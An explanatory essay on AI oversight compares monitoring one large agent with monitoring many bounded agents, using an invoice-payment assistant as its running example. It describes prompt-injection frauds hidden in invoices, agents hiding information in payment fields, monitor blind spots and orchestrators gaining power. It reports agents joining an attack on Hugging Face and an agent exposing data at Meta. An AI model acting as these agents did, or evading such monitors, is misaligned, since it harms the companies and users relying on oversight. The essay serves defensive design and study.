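# Is a system of many small AI agents easier to monitor than one large one?

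## What is being compared and what a monitor does

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web search or a payment system, and uses the result to plan the next step. Developers can give a whole task to one agent or split it among several. AI safety researchers disagree about which is easier to oversee. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour splitting the task. They argue that if every agent has deliberate limits on what it knows and may do, people can verify and monitor the exchanges between agents, whereas one large general model is mostly a black box. Eric Drexler's older picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services has a similar appeal. Others answer that the dangerous behaviour then moves into the exchanges, which are numerous and partly hidden.

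The dispute has become practical because laboratories now put hundreds or thousands of agents on one task. In October 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. The largest public example is the group of agents that produced a proof OpenAI announced in September for a famous open problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and produced the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, an average of more than eight messages a second. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout but does not explain how.

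The main benefit of extra agents seems to be saving time. Understanding AI cites Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, where the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord of Oxford University uses an exponent λ to measure how well such work spreads across agents. It equals 1 when agents never get in each other's way, and he estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If output per hour grows as the number of agents to the power λ, ten times the agents do roughly three to five times the work. That is inefficient and expensive, and Fortune (2026) made the same complaint about the hundreds of agents that the coding company Cursor set to building a web browser. A laboratory in a hurry may accept the expense anyway. Extra agents may also offer more than speed,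 since researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that a team finished and a lone agent never did.

Ordinary companies are well behind this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that few of these firms connect agents on purpose. The main exception is coding tools, which start worker agents to do parts of a job.

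### An assistant that pays invoices

A company might want an assistant to read each supplier's invoice, match it to an order and pay the supplier.

The company could build it as one agent with access to the mailbox, the order database and the bank connection. The agent would take an invoice from arrival to payment in one continuous run. This is a single system, which much of the literature calls monolithic.

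The company could instead build a divided system, one that its designers split into several agents with different, limited roles. A reader agent turns the invoice into a short form with the supplier, the amount and the order number. A matcher looks up the order and compares it with the form. An approver decides whether the company owes the money, and a payer sends it. An orchestrator, an agent above the others, divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results.

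The reader, the matcher, the approver and the payer are bounded agents, meaning that their designers have deliberately limited what each one knows, computes, may access or may do. They pass information to each other through defined channels called interfaces. For example, the reader can send the matcher only its form. Each agent also has a contract, a checkable statement of what it may receive, must return and may access. The matcher's contract lets it receive the form and read the order database, and requires it to return an order number with a yes or a no. If the matcher opens the mailbox, it breaks its contract, and a very simple program can detect that.

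The payer may pay at most $5,000 at a time, and no supplier may get more than $10,000 a day without human approval. The company holds the single agent to the same limits to keep the comparison fair. A monitor can check the $5,000 limit by looking at each payment on its own, but to check the $10,000 limit it needs a running daily total for each supplier across all runs.

Accountants have long kept the person who requests a payment separate from the person who approves it. Reid and colleagues list this separation of duties among the existing practices that organisations can extend to AI agents.

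### Three arrangements with one name

People use "many agents", "multi-agent system" and especially "swarm" for at least three different things. *Agent swarms*, from the British environment department Defra, describes a proof of concept in which specialist agents divide up policy analysis under a central orchestrator, with a human approval step. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines a swarm as any group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which covers nearly any multi-agent system. Understanding AI uses the word for agents that are mostly clones of each other.

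Parallel copies, or clones, are a separate arrangement in which many runs of the same general model work at the same time. The invoice company would have this arrangement if it ran fifty copies of its single agent and gave each a share of the post. Every copy could read, match, approve and pay. OpenAI's 10,000 mathematician agents are also parallel copies. OpenAI divided them into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem, but did not mention specialised roles in its account.

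Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one whose agents can affect what the others do or know through any channel, including a shared folder. By that definition, fifty parallel copies with no channel between them are fifty single systems, but they become a multi-agent system once one leaves a file where another will find it. In July 2026, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

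Copies that communicate can also start to divide the work among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum and all received the same prompt, to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. From the outside, this looks much like a system with assigned roles, but no human had written the roles down beforehand, so a monitor had no role description to check any agent's behaviour against.

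In an open population, agents with different owners interact without a common designer. The invoice company joins one when a supplier's agent starts sending the invoices and arguing about a deduction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general capability may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own, while safety research has mostly prepared for one monolithic system. Reid and colleagues distinguish populations whose owners have agreed on common rules from those with no governing authority, and warn that a firm's controls on its own agents are not enough in either.

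Even careful writers can easily mix these up. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) first described swarms as popular coding tools use them, with one main loop handing out sub-steps to others. He then added a correction, because OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops in the Hugging Face case.

The mix-up leads to bad arguments about oversight. The claim that each agent can only do a little harm is fair for a matcher that cannot reach the bank, but false for fifty copies that each hold the bank connection. The claim that agents will catch each other's mistakes assumes that they make different mistakes, and copies often don't. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. The claim that the company can read the messages may hold for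 interfaces it built itself. A supplier's agent sends messages too, but its reasoning sits on someone else's computers. The mix-up can also exaggerate the risk. An attack by agents with broad abilities and an improvised message board is weak evidence against a design with narrow permissions and fixed forms.

Hyland and colleagues also have this problem to some extent. Their safety argument depends on designed limits and readable interfaces, so it applies to divided systems. Elsewhere, though, they count voting among identical agents as a benefit of the approach, and they allow for components with different owners. They say that their proposal is not preferable under all circumstances. It may well be right for the invoice assistant, but that would not show much about 10,000 copies or a market.

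Ease of monitoring may not decide which arrangement developers choose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared several ways of using up to 100 agents on long tasks, from writing fast code to formal proofs. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers ran both. The members of these teams shared a forum and had no roles. When one agent assigned the work instead, the teams did worse. Delegation can still improve results: *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that an agent that starts four or five workers beats a solo agent, though at a much higher cost. But if teams of identical agents without roles keep performing better, developers will have a reason to drop the roles that the oversight argument depends on.

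### From record to action

Monitoring has four steps: collecting a record of what the agents do, judging it, raising an alarm when something looks wrong, and having someone act on the alarm. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, find unsolved problems at each step.

A trace is the record of one agent's run. A full trace contains the inputs, the tool calls, the outputs and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to reason before it answers or acts. The single invoice agent produces one long trace per invoice, while the divided system produces a shorter trace for each agent, plus the forms that pass between them. Either record can be incomplete. For example, if the reader and the payer can both write to a shared folder that nobody logs, the folder is an unobserved channel, which is a route by which agents affect each other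 that the monitor does not record.

A company can use people, programs or both to judge the record. A per-agent monitor looks at one agent's trace at a time, so it could flag a $6,000 payment sent by the payer. A system-level monitor judges the combined activity of all the agents. If there are several payers, only a system-level monitor can track the daily total paid to a supplier.

The next steps are the alarm and the response, which may be to block the action, ask a human, stop the agent or undo the damage. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* describes Watcher, a commercial monitor from Apollo Research that checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect. A quick general check covers every proposed action, and suspicious ones go on to a stronger or more specialised monitor. That monitor can request human approval, or refuse the action and explain why. A monitor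 that reads the logs overnight can only report damage that has already happened.

Two rates measure a monitor's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose the invoice assistant completes 10,020 runs in a month, and 20 of them are harmful because they pay a fake supplier. If the monitor flags 18 of the harmful runs and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Staff then have 118 alarms to look into, and about 85% of them are false. This share is high despite the low false alarm rate because harmless runs are 500 times as common as harmful ones.

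Neither a monitor's detection rate nor its false alarm rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every run has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Too many alerts also tire the people who review them. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones.

### What "easier" can mean

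"Easier to monitor" can mean cheaper to monitor. Storing every reasoning step and tool call is expensive, and so is running a second AI to review them. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that check a model's outputs for forbidden content, once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on what the light check flagged.

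"Easier" can also mean that the monitor is more likely to catch harm at the same false alarm rate. This may conflict with low cost. In a two-stage design like Anthropic's, a fake supplier that gets past the light check never reaches the careful one. Network engineers save even more by logging one packet of data in a thousand, which is enough to detect a flood of traffic but very unlikely to catch a single bad payment.

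Detection rates don't measure how quickly a monitor catches a problem. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. That would still count as a success in a table of detection rates. At the invoice company, two hours is long enough for the payer to empty an account through $5,000 payments, each within its limit. The company could have a person approve every payment, but suppliers would then wait longer to be paid.

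Finally, a system may be easier to explain after a failure. If the company finds that it has paid for goods that never arrived, it will want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. Reid and colleagues regard it as simple record keeping when there is only one agent. With several, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions from separate logs, and sometimes the chain contains no single point of failure. Dividing the invoice assistant can still help. If the reader's form gives the wrong order number, investigators can find the mistake on the form without searching through several thousand words of reasoning. The form may be useful for this even if the monitoring cost more and the alarm came too late.

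## Limiting what each agent can see and do

The main argument for dividing a system is older than today's AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services that each perform a particular task, and he argued against picturing it as a single mind with its own goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. By that definition, a translation program is a service even if it draws on wide knowledge and translates better than any human. The whole collection, which Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services, can become as capable as one general system because developing new services is itself one of the services.

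Drexler argued that people can control a large system made of opaque parts if they control what goes into each part and what comes out. The parts are opaque because deep learning produces long lists of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret, and he thought it unwise to plan on that changing.

Hyland and colleagues build on this idea but apply it to agents, which can plan, adapt and respond to incentives.

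### Four limits and a contract

Hyland and colleagues name four things a designer can limit: information, computation, authority and affordances (the actions available to an agent). In the invoice assistant, the reader sees incoming invoices but not the order database, which limits its information. A cap on how much text it may write per invoice limits its computation. The approver has the authority to decide that the company owes money, but only the payer has the affordance of sending it, and the payer can't choose whom to pay. Computer security has a similar old rule, called least privilege, of giving every program only the access its job requires.

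Some limits are hard, such as a permission system or a ban on outside communication. Others are soft, such as a penalty during training for side effects. The difference matters a lot to a monitor. A prompt that tells the payer never to send more than $5,000 is a soft limit, because the model may misread it or a fraudster may persuade the model to ignore it. If the bank connection rejects larger payments, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

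The agents' interfaces then need to be just as strict. Hyland and colleagues judge each agent together with its interface, so they think a powerful planner that cannot execute anything may be acceptable, while a weak executor with too many permissions may be dangerous.

A contract puts the limits and the interface in writing. Hyland and colleagues suggest that it should cover an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, data and resources, and the records it must leave for an audit. The payer's contract might look like this:

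| Term | What the payer's contract requires |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One approval at a time, directly from the approver, with a supplier number, an amount, an order number and an approval number. No free text. |
| Data | Read-only access to the list of suppliers' bank accounts. No access to the mailbox or the order database. |
| Tools | The bank connection's payment function and nothing else. |
| Resources | At most $5,000 per payment, one payment per approval number and a fixed amount of computing time. |
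| Outputs | A payment of the approved amount to the account on the list, with the order number as its only reference text, followed by a receipt. Otherwise a refusal, with a reason from a fixed list. |
| Records | A copy of every approval, bank call and receipt, in a log that the payer cannot edit. |

In the notation of Hyland and colleagues, a contract requires every input in a class *X* to produce an output in a class *Y*. For the payer, *X* contains the valid approvals and *Y* contains the payments that match them. A few lines of ordinary code can test whether a payment belongs to *Y*. Testing whether a single general agent handled an invoice properly is much harder, because the test would have to cover everything the agent might do.

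The payer's contract is easy to check partly because it leaves the hard question, whether the company really owes the money, to the approver. If a fake supplier has got onto the list and the approver has approved its invoice, the payer fulfils its contract by paying. The approver's contract can require a matching order, but nobody can write down a complete test for a genuine debt.

The table also leaves out the $10,000 daily limit per supplier. If the company has three payers and each sends the same supplier $4,000, all three keep to their contracts and the company still breaks its limit. Hyland and colleagues state the general problem in one line:

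$$P_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G$$

Each *P* is the contract of one agent, and *G* is the property the company wants from the whole system. Even if every agent satisfies its contract, *G* does not follow automatically. They say the field needs theorems about when *G* does follow, and that without them modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". Groups of agents can also show emergent behaviour that no contract covers.

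### What the limits give a monitor

Many harms require several abilities at once. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier's bank account has changed. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent will read. The single agent reads the line and also holds the bank connection, so one lapse of judgement is enough to send the money. In the divided system, the reader sees the line, but its form has no field for a bank account. The payer never sees the invoice and takes the account from the list.

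The fraud works only if the false account number gets from the reader to the payer, but no interface carries it. Hyland and colleagues argue more generally that if no agent has everything a harm requires, the harm has to cross an interface, where the company can log, filter, verify, slow down or block it.

However, a company could give a single agent the same protection. If the bank connection accepts only a supplier number and looks up the account itself, the single agent can't pay the fraudster's account either. Much of the benefit here comes from limiting the tools, which doesn't require several agents. Splitting a job among agents helps more when the job requires several kinds of access that are dangerous together, because a single agent would need all of them.

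A monitor can also use these limits to work out what an agent cannot know. Drexler points out that a part of a system cannot pass on information it does not have, no matter how it encodes its messages. Because the reader has never seen the order database, a monitor can be sure that a strange message from the reader doesn't contain the prices in that database, even if the monitor can't understand the message. This follows almost from logic alone and hardly needs an experiment, as long as the reader has no other route to the data.

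But this argument covers less than it did in 2019. Drexler requires the information to be absent in training as well as in use, and he had specialised systems in mind. He expected a vision system, for example, to be unable to prove theorems. Today the invoice company would probably run all four agents on the same general language model, with different prompts and permissions. The reader agent would have no access to the company's prices, but it could still explain how invoice fraud works and write code. Permissions limit its private information and tools, but not its general knowledge. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether developers should build bounded agents from scratch or constrain a general model.

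Agents can also infer information they weren't given. If the matcher sent its yes or no back to the reader, the reader could find the value of an order by submitting forms with different amounts. Drexler accepts that inference blurs the boundary, but only within limits. For example, he says that nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

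Hyland and colleagues also warn that an agent may hide forbidden information in a permitted channel. How much it can hide depends on the size of the channel. An invoice amount of up to $5,000 in whole cents can take 500,000 values, which is about 19 bits, or enough for roughly four letters. If the amount also has to match an order, the agent can hide even less. A 200-word comments field could carry a whole message. Whether agents communicate through forms or free text may therefore matter more for monitoring than how many agents there are.

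A narrow role also makes unusual behaviour easier to notice. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. It would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins to deliver in food might trigger a warning. A monitor can spot such a request from the list of services the system calls, without understanding the system's reasoning.

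At the invoice company, the single agent opens the mailbox hundreds of times a day, so one more visit gives a monitor no information. The payer has no reason to open it, so a single attempt justifies an alarm, and that rule should produce almost no false alarms. Hyland and colleagues suggest similar checks, such as whether a planner is avoiding the agent that verifies its plans, or whether a coding agent has added network connections it can't explain.

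These checks catch only agents that leave their roles. In the earlier example, all 20 harmful runs that month paid a fake supplier. The reader agent could have copied those invoices correctly, the matcher could have found orders that a dishonest employee had entered, and the payer could have followed its approvals. In that case, a monitor that checked each agent against its contract would have flagged none of the 20 runs.

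Drexler had another reason to expect narrow agents to behave. He argued that developers who optimise a component hard for one task will remove everything that does not serve the task, leaving it no spare capacity for schemes of its own. According to Shah's summary, Drexler also held that a service can be extremely good at its task without learning while it runs. Shah replied that the usual worry is about systems that do learn or plan while they run. His objection applies to language-model agents because they plan while they run.

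These arguments are mostly not backed by measurements. Hyland and colleagues ran no experiments for their paper, and its shorter web version lists comparing bounded and monolithic systems, on the same tasks and with the same resources, as an open problem. They don't estimate how many more harmful runs a monitor would catch after the invoice company divided its assistant, or how many false alarms it would raise. The gain may also be small for a company that had already limited its single agent's tools.

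### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Hyland and colleagues say a secure company assistant should never let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and unrestricted communication with the outside. This combination is commonly called the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose the single invoice agent also answers suppliers' questions by email. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice to reveal its competitors' prices. The agent follows the instruction, finds the prices in the order database and sends them in its reply. The leak depends on the agent's access to invoices, the database and email. Removing any one would prevent it, but the agent needs all three to do its job. The company could restrict the agent to a few standard replies, but it would then answer suppliers' questions less well. This example is a much stronger reason to divide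 the work among several agents than the false bank account.

In the divided system, the reader handles the untrusted invoices but can't see the orders or send email. The matcher sees the orders but receives only the form. A fifth agent, the correspondent, writes to suppliers and receives only text that a separate checker has approved. The prices would get out only if the supplier's request passed through the form, the matcher answered it, and the checker approved the answer. Hyland and colleagues say this would require the interface policy to fail, not just a model's judgement.

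Designers can easily overlook a way for an agent to send messages outside the system. For example, a bank transfer often carries a short reference text that the recipient can read. If the paying agent wrote this text itself, it could send out a few words with every payment, so the sample contract allows only the order number.

The rule is meant only to prevent leaks, so an agent can follow it and still be dangerous. To steal money, for example, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments.

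The system as a whole still has all three kinds of access, and agents may recombine them by delegating to each other. If the matcher could send free text to the correspondent, much of the protection would be lost. Hyland and colleagues therefore see safety as depending on the whole network of connections between agents as well as on each agent. The company can check part of this before running the system by drawing the agents as points and the permitted channels as arrows, then looking for every route by which text from an invoice could pull private data into an outgoing email. The diagram will show only the channels the designers know about.

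### Whether divided systems can compete

In 2019 the most common objection was that nobody would want to build systems of many small agents once something better was available. The AI researcher Richard Ngo framed this as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

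Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that does not divide well. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split this between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He objected to requiring humans to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, though not to modules in general. He expected systems free to learn their own internal structure to do much better. If he was right, competition would push developers to give up the readable structure that helps with monitoring.

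Shah agreed. In computer vision and language processing, developers had got better results from training one system to do the whole task, known as end-to-end training, than from systems with separate hand-designed stages. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected structured systems to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power, data and models grew. His examples came from real systems, unlike most of the argument on either side, but they were about performance and predated language-model agents.

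Drexler thought that a unified agent only seems simpler and more efficient because its workings are hidden. In his report, he argued that a general agent must contain the equivalent of a wide range of services and some way of coordinating them, and that broad abilities are best built from well-focused ones. According to Shah's summary, Drexler reasoned that most complex tasks contain subtasks that don't interact much, so splitting up the tasks improves both efficiency and generality.

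Seven years later, both sides have some support. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with several components have become dominant. But Ngo had argued that if many services need the same mental abilities, it is more efficient to put those abilities in one system, and general language models fit that prediction well. In the large groups of agents that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, the members share a general model and are not narrow programs. Drexler seems to have been right that there would be many agents, and Ngo that they would share a general system. This is not very reassuring for anyone who relies on each agent being narrow.

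Hyland and colleagues accept that their systems will have less general capability for the same computing power, but think the ability to restrict and verify them is worth that loss. They would still use a single system for work that requires keeping everything in one context, or a long sequence of steps that each depend on the last. They cite experiments suggesting that several agents do better on work that can run in parallel or that has distinct roles. The results of Wang and colleagues, whose teams did better without assigned roles, suggest that there may be some loss of capability even on parallel work. None of these results shows how well anyone could monitor the systems.

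Routine invoice work can be split well among small agents, but a six-month dispute over partial deliveries probably can't, because someone has to look at the emails, orders and payments together. The company could give disputes to a member of staff, or to a general agent that can read everything but can't pay anyone or send email. Hyland and colleagues allow such exceptions. They want developers to grant generality deliberately where a task needs it, rather than to every component by default.

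Competition could also make the interfaces between agents harder to read, even if the system stays divided. A commenter on Shah's summary suggested training several language services together so that they share what they learn. Shah replied that what they shared would become more specialised and harder for humans to interpret. If the invoice company trained the reader and the matcher together, and rewarded them only for correct matches, only the fixed form would keep their messages readable. Hyland and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to stop agents from inventing compact codes when they have little room to communicate. A small channel limits how much an agent can hide, but it also gives the agent a reason to write in code.

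### Abilities that designers cannot separate

The approver has to recognise fake invoices, so it needs to know what a convincing fake looks like, and that knowledge would also help it commit fraud. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects planning, persuasion and technical knowledge, and say that limits are not a complete solution.

They propose separating what an agent knows from what it has the authority to do. Designers can also separate planning from execution, access to data from communication, and the right to propose from the right to approve. The approver can keep its knowledge of fraud as long as it can't write invoices, change the list of suppliers or send payments. This works reasonably well for fraud, since no money is lost until a payment goes out. It works less well when the agent's ordinary output does the harm, as when an agent that already has the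 authority to write letters to customers writes a manipulative one.

Hyland and colleagues assume in their diagrams that an agent becomes dangerous when it has too much of one ability, but they acknowledge that small amounts of several may be enough. They also don't know whether a designer can restrict one ability without the agent using others to compensate. For instance, an agent with a small budget for planning might save notes and continue its plan the next time it runs.

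Someone could also deliberately recombine the separate abilities. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop a person from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. Shah answered that people could still inspect the plan as it passed between the services. But Wei Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed the step that made the plan readable to humans. Peter McCluskey thought that Drexler's scheme relied on responsible organisations restricting who could use the planning service. He called the assumption that such organisations would build it first one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

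Drexler wrote that his approach would mitigate the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Anyone with a good enough set of services could use them to build an unsafe agent.

### An orchestrator with too much power

Some person or system has to combine the work of limited agents. Ngo imagined an overseer service that could combine other services to perform any task. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to run for as long as its plans took, so the limits on time and scope that make an ordinary service safe would hardly apply to it. If it also had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such an overseer could compete.

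Drexler's later essay proposes something like this, modelled on human institutions. Several AI systems suggest competing plans, and humans choose between them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan within a defined authority and budget, while others monitor the results. He expects critics and competitors to make collusion difficult. Hyland and colleagues add the condition that the agents must not all make the same mistakes. If the approver and the agent that checks its work run on the same model, one well-written fake invoice may fool both.

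Hyland and colleagues warn that if coordination requires a general agent with access to all the information and tools, the system is monolithic again at a higher level. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several of them check each other, publishing the rules by which they assign tasks, and sending safety-critical decisions to humans or certified systems. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them.

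The invoice assistant hardly needs an intelligent orchestrator for ordinary invoices. They always go from the reader to the matcher, then to the approver, then to the payer, and a short conventional program can run that sequence without reading them. Even if the company uses a language model as the orchestrator, the payer's contract limits the damage the model can do. The payer accepts approvals only from the approver, so the orchestrator can decide which agent works next but can't approve a payment. The company would lose this protection if it let the orchestrator carry messages between agents and rewrite them.

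Exceptions put pressure on these limits. One supplier sends two invoices for the same order, another sends a credit note, and a third has merged with a competitor and changed its name. To handle these cases itself, the orchestrator needs to see more and decide more. Ngo expected similar pressure throughout the economy. He argued that once people can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, companies will take people out of the process to save time, and narrow systems will merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. At the invoice company, the merging might begin when a manager gives the orchestrator access to the mailbox so that it stops asking staff about credit notes.

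## Dividing work into steps that can be checked

Limits on access make it obvious when an agent leaves its role, but they don't help much when it does its assigned work badly. A second argument for dividing work is that if a task consists entirely of small enough steps, people can check work that none of them could judge as a whole. A manager who can't judge how well an agent handled a long dispute over deliveries may still easily judge whether a supplier admitted in one email that ten pallets were late.

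### Ought's experiments with people

Researchers call this approach factored cognition. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* as repeatedly splitting a complex mental task into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier to solve. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. For example, a person working on one piece of a physics problem doesn't need to know that the problem is about physics.

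The AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted to use this idea in training. His method starts with a weak model that people have reason to trust. Several copies work together on a task too hard for one. Developers then train a new model to imitate the group, and repeat the process. A reader of Goldhaber and Evans's post compared such a system to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an overseer only has to follow the official flow of information. The reader added that training does not produce this behavior by default, since people in real bureaucracies also learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

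This works only if hard tasks can be split into steps. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used people to test whether they can, because the language models of the time were too weak.

In autumn 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before passing notes and code to the next person. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers solved four problems in a total of 48 hours. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code remained after the last of 41 people finished, because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large problem. Goldhaber and Evans draw few conclusions, since the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems. Still, the mistake suggests that oversight by many reviewers who each get a brief look may miss errors.

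Ought then switched from dividing the work to dividing its evaluation. One reason was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about music reviews. Two experts had read a review, and one was trying to deceive a judge who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions to find out which expert was honest. Each question went to another judge, who chose between the experts' two answers in the same way. Ought could not show that this worked reliably, and the number of questions kept growing. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

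Ought (2020) next reported a simpler experiment. Experts wrote claims about 49 film reviews, about half of them false, and supported each claim with sub-claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

With the cut-offs that worked best in hindsight, this method caught 24 of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. For a monitor, that would be a detection rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 58%. With another plausible pair of cut-offs, the method caught 16 false claims and still rejected 12 true ones, so the detection rate fell to 64% and the false alarm rate only to 50%. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

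In a less divided version of the experiment, a judge saw the main claim and the quotations with no sub-claims in between. Ought could not tell whether the divided version did any better. Judges who saw no evidence performed at chance, so the experiment showed that evidence helps. The case for oversight also depends on division itself helping, which the experiment did not show.

Most of the false claims that got through did so because judges didn't notice that something was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Judges accepted the conclusion, but the reviewer had been excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in the step that joined the sub-claims. Ought hoped that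 larger trees with simpler steps would fix such problems. A commenter on Evans's post about the experiment could find no later results and asked what had happened to the project.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Checks on single steps did much better in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared two ways of training a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether the final answer was right, while in process supervision it learns from a mark on each step. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

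The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from a well-known test. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model. The two models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a controlled comparison between smaller models.

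Lightman and colleagues attributed the gain to the extra information in the marks, which show where a mistake is rather than only that the final answer is wrong. They also considered process supervision safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model that learns only from outcomes may get the right answer through bad reasoning. They did not know how far their results would hold outside mathematics.

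The people who marked the steps knew the correct final answer, which helped them notice when they had misunderstood something. Someone reviewing an invoice agent doesn't have the correct answer, because finding it is the agent's job.

Later methods have mostly replaced the human marks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes a half-finished solution many times. The latest step's score is the share of those attempts that reach the known answer. PRIME, a later method, derives step scores from outcomes without a separate marking stage. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the scores measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, so a step that no person would endorse can score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models can exploit badly specified step rewards more easily than outcome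 rewards. Step scores may still be good for training, but they are much less attractive for oversight without the human marks.

### The arithmetic of steps and votes

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is

$$p^s$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. For a million steps, the chance is practically zero.

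The same multiplication affects a monitor that checks every step. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, and a single rejection raises an alarm, it will raise one on 63% of harmless 100-step runs.

Voting can fix the agent's problem. Ought had already started to give the same sub-task to several people, because even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule that keeps asking for new answers to a step until one answer leads by *k* votes. If there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

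$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Swapping every vote in a sequence where the right answer wins produces a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The right answer had exactly *k* more votes than the wrong one, so the original sequence is (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, which gives the formula.

The results for a million steps at *p* = 0.99 are:

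| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong result on one step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

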